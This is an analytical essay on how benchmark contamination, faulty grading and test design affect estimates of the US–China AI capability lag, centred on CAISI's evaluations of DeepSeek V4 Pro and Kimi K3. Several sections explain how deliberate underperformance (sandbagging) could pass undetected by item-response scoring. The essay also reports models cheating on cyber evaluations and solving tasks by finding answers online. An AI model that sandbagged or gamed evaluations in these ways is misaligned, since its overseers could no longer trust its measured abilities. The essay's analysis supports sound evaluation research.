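Both scores in each of Donahue's pairs come from the same questions. A model that has memorised the answers will do well whoever runs the test, so Donahue's method can show whether developers report their scores honestly but cannot detect training on test data.

Leech's comparison, from late 2025, addresses this problem using the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a yearly contest for school students. A model that finished training in 2024 cannot have been trained on the 2025 questions, so if its score on the 2024 exam came partly from memory, it should do worse on the 2025 exam. The 2025 exam was no harder for people, who did 4% better than the year before.

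In Artificial Analysis's results, the scores of seven Chinese models fell by an average of 13.7 points and those of 12 Western models by 4.5. Leech repeated the comparison with results from two other groups, GAIR and Vals, and found much smaller differences between Chinese and Western models.

| Source of the results | Average fall, Chinese models | Average fall, Western models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 21% | 10% |
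| GAIR | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Vals | 11.2% | 10.8% |

The drops in the table are percentages of each model's 2024 score. Leech trusted the Artificial Analysis results more because the other two sets included many weak models, and found a similar difference after limiting the analysis to top models. Leech may be right to prefer those results, but this means choosing among three sets of results after seeing them. Even the largest difference had a p-value of 0.09.

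The samples are small too. Each year's AIME has 30 questions, so the average Chinese model lost about four questions and the average Western model one or two. Losses also varied widely between models. MiniMax-M1 lost 23.7 points, while Alibaba's Qwen3 235B lost only 2.0. A more serious weakness is that Leech did not exclude models that finished training after the 2025 exam. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and fell by only 1.6 points. If its training data included the 2025 questions, this small fall doesn't show how it handles new problems. Without excluding such models, nobody can be sure that the questions were new to all of them, though Leech thought the result was clear enough.

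Leech did not claim to have caught anyone cheating. He noted that the falls in score show that some models generalise worse on this task, but not why. He guessed that the true Chinese lag was about 12 months, compared with the three months people often quoted. Tveit Ihle found longer lags on private tests than on public ones, which also suggests that the true lag is longer than the quoted figure.

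Donahue's and Leech's results are compatible, because developers in two countries could be equally honest in reporting their scores even if one country's models depended more on familiar questions.

### Exact copies and near-copies

A model can score much higher on a test if its training data included the questions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch. They added between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, to the training data. With up to ten copies, the models did about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum.

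The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised text and not learned mathematics. Making the models choose their words more randomly also cut scores, by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated models and about two for lightly contaminated ones. An evaluator can therefore check for exact contamination with little effort by rewording questions or raising the randomness. The threshold of 100 copies may not apply to frontier models, though, because larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and the largest model in the experiment had nearly 6,000 times fewer parameters than the 2 trillion in the Chinese draft rules.

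Near-copies, which pose the same problem in different words, are harder to filter out. For example, a benchmark might ask for a program that flattens a nested list when the training data contain a different program for the same job. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, including Leech (2026), searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found near-copies for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of contest problems. The filters that developers use to remove test questions caught few of them; the best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces near-copies and well under 1% of the MBPP ones.

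To measure the effect, the team used MuSR, a reasoning test for which they had found no near-copies in Olmo's data. They split it into two halves of 125 questions, wrote four near-copies of each question in one half, and mixed these 500 items into 10,000 training examples. They then tested the trained models on the other half. Scores were higher than those of the same models trained on clean data, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), 9.9 for Qwen3 (8 billion) and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 (9 billion). In more concentrated experiments with Olmo 3, the gain reached 22 points. Scores on a control test of similar reasoning barely changed in most runs, although Olmo 3 scored near chance on that test, so a real improvement might not have shown up.

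The share of near-copies was realistic for each question, because the team had estimated that about four in 10,000 training examples were near-copies of any given MBPP problem. But the near-copies of all 125 questions together made up a large share of the training set, 5%. The effect also varied between benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, near-copies brought almost no gain, and one type lowered scores by more than 8 points.

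Still, the MuSR result casts doubt on the common remedy of keeping some of a benchmark's questions secret. If training on some questions raises scores on others of the same type, scores on the secret questions can be inflated too. The same could happen with a new year's AIME, which closely resembles the old ones. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend adding a control test from the same field but in a different form. A gain on the benchmark without a gain on the control suggests that the model has learned the format.

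### Tests that mark correct answers wrong

A faulty test can make a model look weaker than it is. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems. For each one, the model receives the code and a description of a fault, and its fix must pass every hidden test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

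In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8% of problems, the tests checked for features that were not specified in the description.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. But models passed some of the flawed problems, apparently because they had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled the release notes of the software it was fixing. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original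 fixes or details of problem descriptions. All three are American models, so contamination is not limited to Chinese developers.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers judged 249 tasks broken, and a review assisted by AI agents found 200. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The best pass rate was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Since the engineers found 482 tasks sound, a model with that score must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. The score may therefore be too high or too low, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

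Marking software can have simpler faults. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used testing program gave MATH's own reference answers a score of about 70%, and they helped its developers correct it. Such faults distort comparisons because they don't lower every model's score by the same amount. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a benchmark that accepted "$5" and rejected "5 dollars". It also reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest in one comparison of models after researchers corrected the faulty questions.

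### What a clean comparison requires

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a score as the sum of a model's true quality, a systematic error and random noise. For a comparison between models A and B, this gives:

measured lead of A = true lead + (systematic error of A − systematic error of B) + noise

A systematic error cancels out if it affects both models equally, but distorts the comparison if it affects one more than the other. Each requirement of a clean comparison removes one source of this unequal error.

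Unseen tasks remove the points that a model gains from remembered answers. Given the MuSR experiment, at least some of these tasks should differ in form from well-known benchmarks, as well as being unpublished. CAISI used held-out tests in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a wider programme of blind testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part. The programme will at first cover models that process images as well as text.

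The evaluator should also choose the tests, and decide how to combine their results, before seeing any scores. This prevents the error that comes from selecting tests by their outcome, deliberately or not. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally capable models on ten benchmarks, and the score difference on each has a standard error of 3 points. On average, the benchmark most favourable to model A will show it about 4.6 points ahead, so an evaluator who published only that result would report a lead that doesn't exist. The evaluator should also check for broken questions before seeing the ranking, because corrections made afterwards can favour one side.

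Giving every model the same tools and token budget removes differences in elicitation. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. But an equal token budget can still disadvantage a model that writes more before answering. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 120B, for example, needs more than 32,000 tokens to complete GPQA Diamond properly.

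It isn't obvious what counts as an equal set-up. MiniMax, another Chinese company, reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on one benchmark with the company's own interface than with the standard one that most evaluators use. Giving both models the standard interface would handicap MiniMax, while tailoring the set-up to each model lets the evaluator's skill affect the result. Epoch AI suggests using a standard scaffold to compare models and the leading commercial products to find out how much they can do. An evaluator with enough money could publish both results, and the higher one would be the better lower bound on capability.

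Checking that a model is running correctly removes errors made by the company that hosts it. This matters especially for Chinese models, because many have open weights and outside companies host them. Epoch AI ran the same open-weight models through different hosts and got different scores. Some hosts cut answers short or returned empty ones, and another ignored the setting for how much the model should reason. Newer models suffered most, which makes the current frontier harder to measure. If an evaluator misses such faults, they add to the apparent lead of closed American models.

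Evaluators usually reproduce a known score as a check before starting the real test. The developer's own service is a good reference, but sending it secret questions reveals them to the developer. If the model's weights are open, the evaluator can compare a private copy with the developer's service on public questions, then run the secret questions only on the private copy.

Repeated runs with a stated error show how much of a difference could be noise. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. Repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the luck of which questions are in the test. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error from the choice of questions is about:

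√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.8 and GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, this standard error is 2.8 points, and repeating the test doesn't reduce it. Reducing it to 1 point would take 1,600 questions. The error in the difference between two models' scores is smaller if both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show how statistical models can separate these sources of variation and estimate each question's difficulty.

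Few published comparisons meet all five requirements. CAISI has drafted guidance for evaluators, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

### A developer who wants a low score

Suppose that a comparison does meet them all. Country A's model can solve 70% of the new tasks and country B's can solve 68%, but B's developer has trained its model to hold back and it solves only 60%. The measured lead is 10 points when the true lead is 2. If h_A and h_B are the points that each side hides, and every other error is zero, then:

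measured lead of A = true lead + h_B − h_A

None of the five requirements reduces h_B. *AI Sandbagging* showed with password-locked models that new questions do not help. Fixing the tests in advance restrains only the evaluator. B's model underperforms even with equal tools and budgets. If the developer serves the same weakened model to everyone, the tested model will match the developer's own service. More runs and questions only narrow the interval around 60%.

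Donahue's and Leech's methods would even make B's developer look good. If the developer published the 60%, an independent tester would get the same score, and Donahue would record an excess of zero. If the model held back equally on old and new exams, Leech would find no drop in its scores and might conclude that the model generalised well.

Old, contaminated questions might be more useful against this developer than new ones. OpenAI's probes showed that some models can recite the published fix for a software problem. If such a model fails when asked to solve that problem, an evaluator has reason to be suspicious. The failure would be weak evidence, since a model can remember a fix without connecting it to the task, and a careful developer could also suppress the memory.

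A clean comparison makes the lower bounds, L_A and L_B, more reliable, because when a model solves a new task, the evaluator can be fairly sure that it did not remember the answer. But A's smallest possible lead also depends on U_B, and B's failures on new questions are no better evidence of U_B than its failures on old ones.

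## The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in a way that nearly met the requirements for a clean comparison. On 1 May it reported that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and was about eight months behind the American frontier. The gap was about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

### How CAISI ran the tests

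CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains and says it committed to this set in advance instead of choosing tests by their results. The last row of the table shows a single capability score for each model, which combines its results.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
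| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
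| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Capability score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI describes two of the nine benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, as held-out and uncontaminated. CAISI built PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI used the "semi-private" version, which a limited number of third parties may have seen. The cyber test has 285 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

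CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on rented cloud chips, using DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning. DeepSeek therefore never saw the questions, and no outside host could introduce faults. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. This check is useful, but it could have missed a fault in how the model used software tools, because GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test. PortBench and the cyber test require long sequences of actions with such tools.

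All the models used the same agent software and the same token budgets: 1 million "weighted tokens" for PortBench and the cyber test, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent usually rereads its earlier work at every step, so total input grows quickly. An agent that had written 400,000 tokens and read 1 million different ones would reach the limit of 1 million (400,000 + 230,000 + 370,000) when its total input came to 18.5 million.

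CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, agent software and budgets. Even when all models are tested under the same conditions, those conditions can lower some models' scores more than others'. When CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, for example, the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt from its developer, Z.ai, so CAISI used the prompt.

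### From scores to odds

To combine the results, CAISI used the simplest form of item response theory. Epoch AI's index gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, but CAISI's model gives each task a difficulty and nothing else:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the same logistic function as in Epoch's formula. The odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out:

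odds for A ÷ odds for B = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

The formula therefore assumes that one model's advantage over another, expressed in odds, is the same on every task.

CAISI converts θ to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. (In May it gave the rule as a factor of three for every 200 points, which is nearly the same.) GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task were higher by a factor of:

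10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

If GPT-5.5 has an 80% chance of solving a task, its odds are 4 to 1. DeepSeek's odds are lower by a factor of 14, which gives it a 22% chance. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the factor is between about 11 and 18. Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead of DeepSeek, which corresponds to a factor of three.

The fourteenfold difference in odds is larger than the difference on any benchmark in the table where neither model had a perfect score. The largest of those is on the cyber test, where 71% against 32% is a fivefold difference in odds. Benchmark averages reduce the difference because they mix tasks that both models find easy with tasks that neither can do. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of three kinds of task, and GPT-5.5 solves 99%, 80% and 9% of them. With one-fourteenth of the odds, DeepSeek would solve 88%, 22% and 1%. The averages are 63% and 37%,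 and their odds differ by a factor of only three.

CAISI gave each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 14.4 percentage points across the nine benchmarks. Weighting the domains equally raises the gap to 20.0 points, because DeepSeek did badly in the two domains that have only one benchmark each. The weighting is reasonable, since three similar mathematics contests would otherwise make up a third of the result. These averages only approximate CAISI's calculation, which used 16 benchmarks, including older ones, and 35 models.

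DeepSeek attempted only some of the 285 cyber challenges, and CAISI also used the formula to estimate its overall score from those. For example, if a model's capability is 0 and three missing tasks have difficulties of −1, 1 and 2, the formula gives it a 73%, 27% and 12% chance of solving them, or 1.12 expected successes. CAISI did not report how many challenges DeepSeek attempted. When it published the 32% score again in July, it gave a standard error for every other model's score on that test but not for DeepSeek's. Yet this is DeepSeek's only cyber result in the table, and cybersecurity counts for a fifth of the total.

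### Reading eight months from the trend lines

CAISI plotted each model's capability against its release date and fitted a straight line to each country's frontier models. Its July report defines a frontier model as one more capable than every earlier model from the same country. The lines start with OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model at the frontier. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how much earlier the American line reached a given capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro was at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, eight months before the test.

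The margin of error in DeepSeek's score has little effect on the estimated lag. If GPT-5 also scores about 800 points, the American frontier rose by 199 points, or about 33 a month, in the six months to February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. At that rate, an error of 28 points in DeepSeek's score would change the lag by less than a month, whereas the choice of benchmarks changed it by six months.

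DeepSeek is 460 points behind GPT-5.5, a gap that would take 14 months to close at 33 points a month. An American model first reached DeepSeek's level only eight months earlier. The two figures differ because GPT-5.5 was a sudden jump of 261 points over Opus 4.6 within about three months.

### Two sets of benchmarks, two results

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was roughly level with leading American models. On three of CAISI's benchmarks, it trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points (ARC-AGI-2), 34 (PortBench) and 39 (the cyber test). CAISI presented this contrast in a chart, but the half with CAISI's own results showed only benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged. The full table is fairer to DeepSeek, since it shows V4 Pro within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on all the mathematics tests and within 6 on the science tests.

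DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but by 34 on PortBench, which tests software skills on unseen tasks. Contamination is an obvious possible explanation, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern. It scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, against 74% and 44% for DeepSeek. On the eight benchmarks with results for both models, their scores never differed by more than 7 points. Either both developers' models benefited from contamination by a similar amount, or PortBench is harder for models at this level. The cyber challenges are also public, yet they produced the largest gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5.

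DeepSeek could therefore have presented flattering results with honest scores by choosing tests on which the model did well, as developers often do at a launch.

### An interested government and a secret test

The Decoder's suspicion of a political agenda has some basis. NIST's September 2025 press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quotes Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The White House's AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

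CAISI's independence has also weakened. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), CAISI's director lost the job within days of starting in April, the month of the DeepSeek tests. Two former officials told the AP in November that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That request came too late to influence the May report, but it gives readers less reason to trust later ones.

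CAISI has also published results that don't help promote American models. In September 2025, it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But by the following May, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI also reviewed test transcripts and found that GPT-5 had solved three tasks on the cyber benchmark Cybench by finding solutions online, and that o3 had solved one that way. It found no such case among the DeepSeek models it checked.

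An evaluator can report scores honestly and still choose tests that favour one side. Committing to the tests in advance prevents the evaluator from choosing them by their results, but not from choosing areas where it already knows the other side is weak. CAISI had reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed most in software engineering and cybersecurity. A government has good reasons to test those skills, and nothing suggests that CAISI chose them to make DeepSeek look bad. Readers who care more about science or mathematics can look at those rows of the table.

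Outsiders can't check PortBench because CAISI keeps its tasks secret. In an interview in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, defends such secrecy, arguing that models overfit to widely distributed tests and governments therefore need tests that no model has seen. Scale AI has a commercial interest in that view, but the experiments on near-copies of test questions support it.

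The eight-month result depends less on secret tests than the critics suggest. PortBench is the only one of the nine benchmarks that CAISI alone controls. The ARC Prize Foundation holds the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and anyone with enough computing power can run DeepSeek's weights on the seven public benchmarks. Without PortBench, the average gap across domains would drop from 20.0 points to 17.3.

CAISI could also reveal more without disclosing the test questions. CAISI itself advises evaluators with non-public benchmarks to share a representative subset of tasks, or at least the configurations and the method for reviewing transcripts. In May, it published its budgets and agent software and promised a fuller description of PortBench. The wider administration has been less open. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration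 withheld key documents about its voluntary testing scheme from a non-profit group that had sued for them.

The other criticism was that the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady gap while CAISI's showed a widening one. But it was The Decoder that read the trend lines as showing a widening gap. CAISI itself wrote only that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which is compatible with a steady gap. The Artificial Analysis index is not a fixed standard either, since the gap it showed widened sharply when the company gave more weight to private tests in October.

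The length of the lag is disputed. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September 2026. CAISI's estimate of eight months is longer, but close to the seven-month average Epoch AI found for Chinese models.

### CAISI's other reports on Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks covering capabilities, security and censorship. NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

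In December, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, had become the most capable Chinese model but still trailed US models in tasks that require an agent to act over many steps. Kimi solved 40.0% of Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%, but Kimi scored slightly higher on the SMT mathematics contest, with 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%. CAISI called Kimi a "modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1 in domains including cybersecurity. That description fits Cybench, where the two models had the same score, but understates the improvement on the other cyber benchmark, CVE-Bench, where Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%.

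DeepSeek moved closer to the best American score on all four benchmarks that appear in both the earlier reports and the one on V4 Pro. The gap shrank from 14 percentage points to 3 on OTIS-AIME, and from 12 to 7 on SWE-bench Verified. Some of this is a ceiling effect, because GPT-5.5 scored at least 96% on three of the four and had little room to improve. On harder tests that CAISI had added, the gap was more than 30 points. The formula can connect old and new benchmarks through models that took both, but comparing only the headlines will not show a consistent trend.

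In July, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 placed that model level with an American model released six months earlier. By then CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, a test on which DeepSeek had one of its worst results, and added a test of writing software exploits. The decrease from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 may therefore partly reflect the change in tests rather than Chinese progress.

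CAISI's most recent published evaluation of a Chinese model appears to be *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which came out on 23 July and was last updated on 12 August. In June, Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) had relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The two July reports appeared anyway, but in November the Associated Press described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent director. Newer Chinese models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore have no public score on CAISI's scale.

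### Why even underperformance would fit the formula

CAISI's method would not notice a model that hid its ability evenly. Let x_j be 1 if the model solves task j and 0 if it fails, and let w_j be the weight of that task. With the difficulties fixed, the best estimate of θ is the value that satisfies:

Σ w_j (x_j − σ(θ − δ_j)) = 0

The estimate is the capability at which the expected weighted number of successes equals the actual weighted number. Because the estimate depends only on this total, a model that fails easy tasks and solves hard ones gets the same capability score as a model with the opposite pattern if their weighted totals are equal.

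An evaluator who compared each result with its predicted probability could notice a strange pattern. If a model failed a fifth of all tasks at random, for example, it would fail too many of the easy ones. But suppose that it reduced its odds by the same factor on every task, so that its capability appeared lower by an amount h. Its chance of solving a task would then be:

σ((θ − h) − δ_j)

This is exactly the formula for an honest model whose capability is θ − h.

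As an illustration, if DeepSeek V4 Pro were as capable as Opus 4.6 and had hidden the 199-point gap between them, it would have had to cut its odds of solving every task by a factor of about 3.1.

| True chance of solving a task | Chance the model would show |
|---|---|
| 90% | 74% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 10% | 3% |

If the model deliberately underperformed, the measured lag could be eight months when the true lag was two. Underperforming that precisely would be difficult because the model would need to judge how hard each task was for it. A developer could more easily release an earlier or smaller model and keep its best one for internal use. CAISI's score would then be accurate for the released weights but would understate the company's capabilities.

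Nothing in the results suggests that DeepSeek tried to look weak overall. It advertised V4 Pro as equal to much newer American models than the ones CAISI judged it to match. A company could still promote its model's coding skills while hiding its cyber skills. Comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini is a rough check for this. The two models had similar capability scores, so if DeepSeek had suppressed only V4 Pro's cyber skills, its cyber score should have been clearly lower than GPT-5.4 mini's. Instead, both scored 32%. The check is weak because CAISI estimated part of V4 Pro's score with a formula that already assumes its results follow a normal pattern.

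### What CAISI can still do with the weights

CAISI has a copy of V4 Pro that DeepSeek can't change or withdraw, so it can retest the model whenever someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities. It can raise the token budget, allow many attempts at each task and run the cyber challenges that the model never took. It can also train the model further or examine its internal workings for signs of hidden skill.

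Evaluators could also remove a model's trained tendency to refuse requests, since refusals can make a capable model fail a cyber test. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI noted that methods for doing this exist for open-weight models, but it didn't use them. This probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's exploit-writing results, since the model refused none of the ten tasks CAISI checked for refusals.

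CAISI could also compare its private copy with DeepSeek's paid service on public questions. If the service did much better, DeepSeek would be selling a stronger model than the one it released. CAISI did not use DeepSeek's or Z.ai's services for its July report, and it has not published results from any of these checks on V4 Pro.

CAISI has fewer ways to detect hidden ability in American models. For the July report, it accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. The companies' outer safety filters were off, but CAISI did not have the weights. If OpenAI had hidden 100 points of GPT-5.5's ability, the true gap to DeepSeek would have been 560 points instead of 460. CAISI would have found this harder to detect than the same deception in a Chinese model whose weights it holds.

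## The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK AISI tested the model before that deadline and published a joint assessment of its cyber capabilities on 23 July. CAISI did not have its own copy of the weights, although it had one when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two organisations found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models, although it had looked close to them on Moonshot's own tests.

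### Moonshot's claims

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), said it still trailed two American models overall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but consistently beat the other models the company had tested. Axios warned the same day, in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 did real work.

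The full results in Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, are more favorable to K3 than that summary. Across nine coding benchmarks, K3 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on seven, Fable 5 on three, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 on all nine.

American safety filters account for some of this. When a request triggers a filter, the model may refuse, or the service may pass the task to a weaker model, which is called a fallback. On the coding benchmark SWE-Marathon, K3 scored 42.0 and Fable 5 scored 35.0, but Fable 5 had fallbacks on 35% of the tasks. Moonshot acknowledges that these may have lowered its score. On Moonshot's in-house Kimi Code Bench, which includes some cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of 80 tasks and scored 64.8% to K3's 72.9%. If the refused tasks counted as failures, Sol's score on the other 70 was:

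64.8% ÷ (70 ÷ 80) ≈ 74.1%

According to the launch post, the refusals affected 10% of tasks, which would make the result 72%. If the refused tasks were about as hard as the rest, refusals could therefore explain all or nearly all of K3's eight-point lead over Sol.

The model card has no benchmark devoted to hacking, so Moonshot had claimed very little about the skill the two institutes tested. The institutes' results don't refute Moonshot's other claims.

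### What the institutes found

The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in one component of the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines UK AISI and CAISI's published figures with the more exact ExploitBench scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

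| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks on which the model reached the highest level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full completions of the network in ten attempts | 1 | not reported | 6 and 7 for the two best |

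The 44-point gap on ExploitBench is too large to be luck. If each of the 41 tasks is treated as a simple pass or fail, a score of 32% has a standard error of about 7 points from the choice of tasks alone. K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain, though K3 also did better on the network test. K3 did not reach the highest level on any of the 41 tasks. A model with a 7% chance of reaching it on each task would still miss it on all 41 about one time in 20, so K3's rate under these conditions was probably below 7%, compared with 49% for the American models.

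K3's one full completion on the network matters more than its average because it shows that K3 can carry out the whole attack, though its other nine attempts must have ended at about step 15 on average. A user would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success at a rate of one in ten, but only two at a rate of seven in ten. Part of the gap between these rates is therefore a difference in reliability, which a user can make up for by paying for more attempts. However, one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

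Step 17 is not quite halfway in difficulty. TechInformed points out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The network also had no active defenders.

A success counts towards a lower bound on a model's capability only if the model didn't cheat. Two days before the K3 results came out, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. The joint assessment doesn't say whether anyone checked the successful runs of either country's models for cheating.

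*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) noted that the published results also don't name the American models. Without the names, readers can't look up release dates and convert the results into a lag in months. Averaging several American models' scores also hides the best score, which must have been at least 76.2% on ExploitBench. The gap between the two countries' best tested models was probably larger than the published gap.

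### How the test conditions affected the gap

The institutes switched off the outer safety filters on the American models but left K3 as it was. This was the right choice for measuring capability, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. With the filters on, the American models would have refused some tasks, as they did in Moonshot's tests, and the measured gap between them and K3 would have been too small. If the American models still refused a few tasks because of their training, the true gap is slightly larger than the measured one.

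For ordinary customers, the gap between the American models and K3 is smaller than 44 points, because the American versions on sale have their filters on. A customer might even get more help with an attack from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

Testing K3 before Moonshot released its weights could have widened or narrowed the measured gap. The institutes could not run a private copy, train it further or compare the hosted model with the weights released later. A fault in the hosting would have lowered K3's scores. A host could also have served a stronger model than the one Moonshot planned to release, or a weaker one if it wanted a low cyber score. There is no evidence that anyone did either, and Moonshot had reason to want good scores a week after launch.

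The hosting also limited which tests the institutes could run. They cite "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" without explaining the problem. They may not have wanted to send private tasks to someone else's server.

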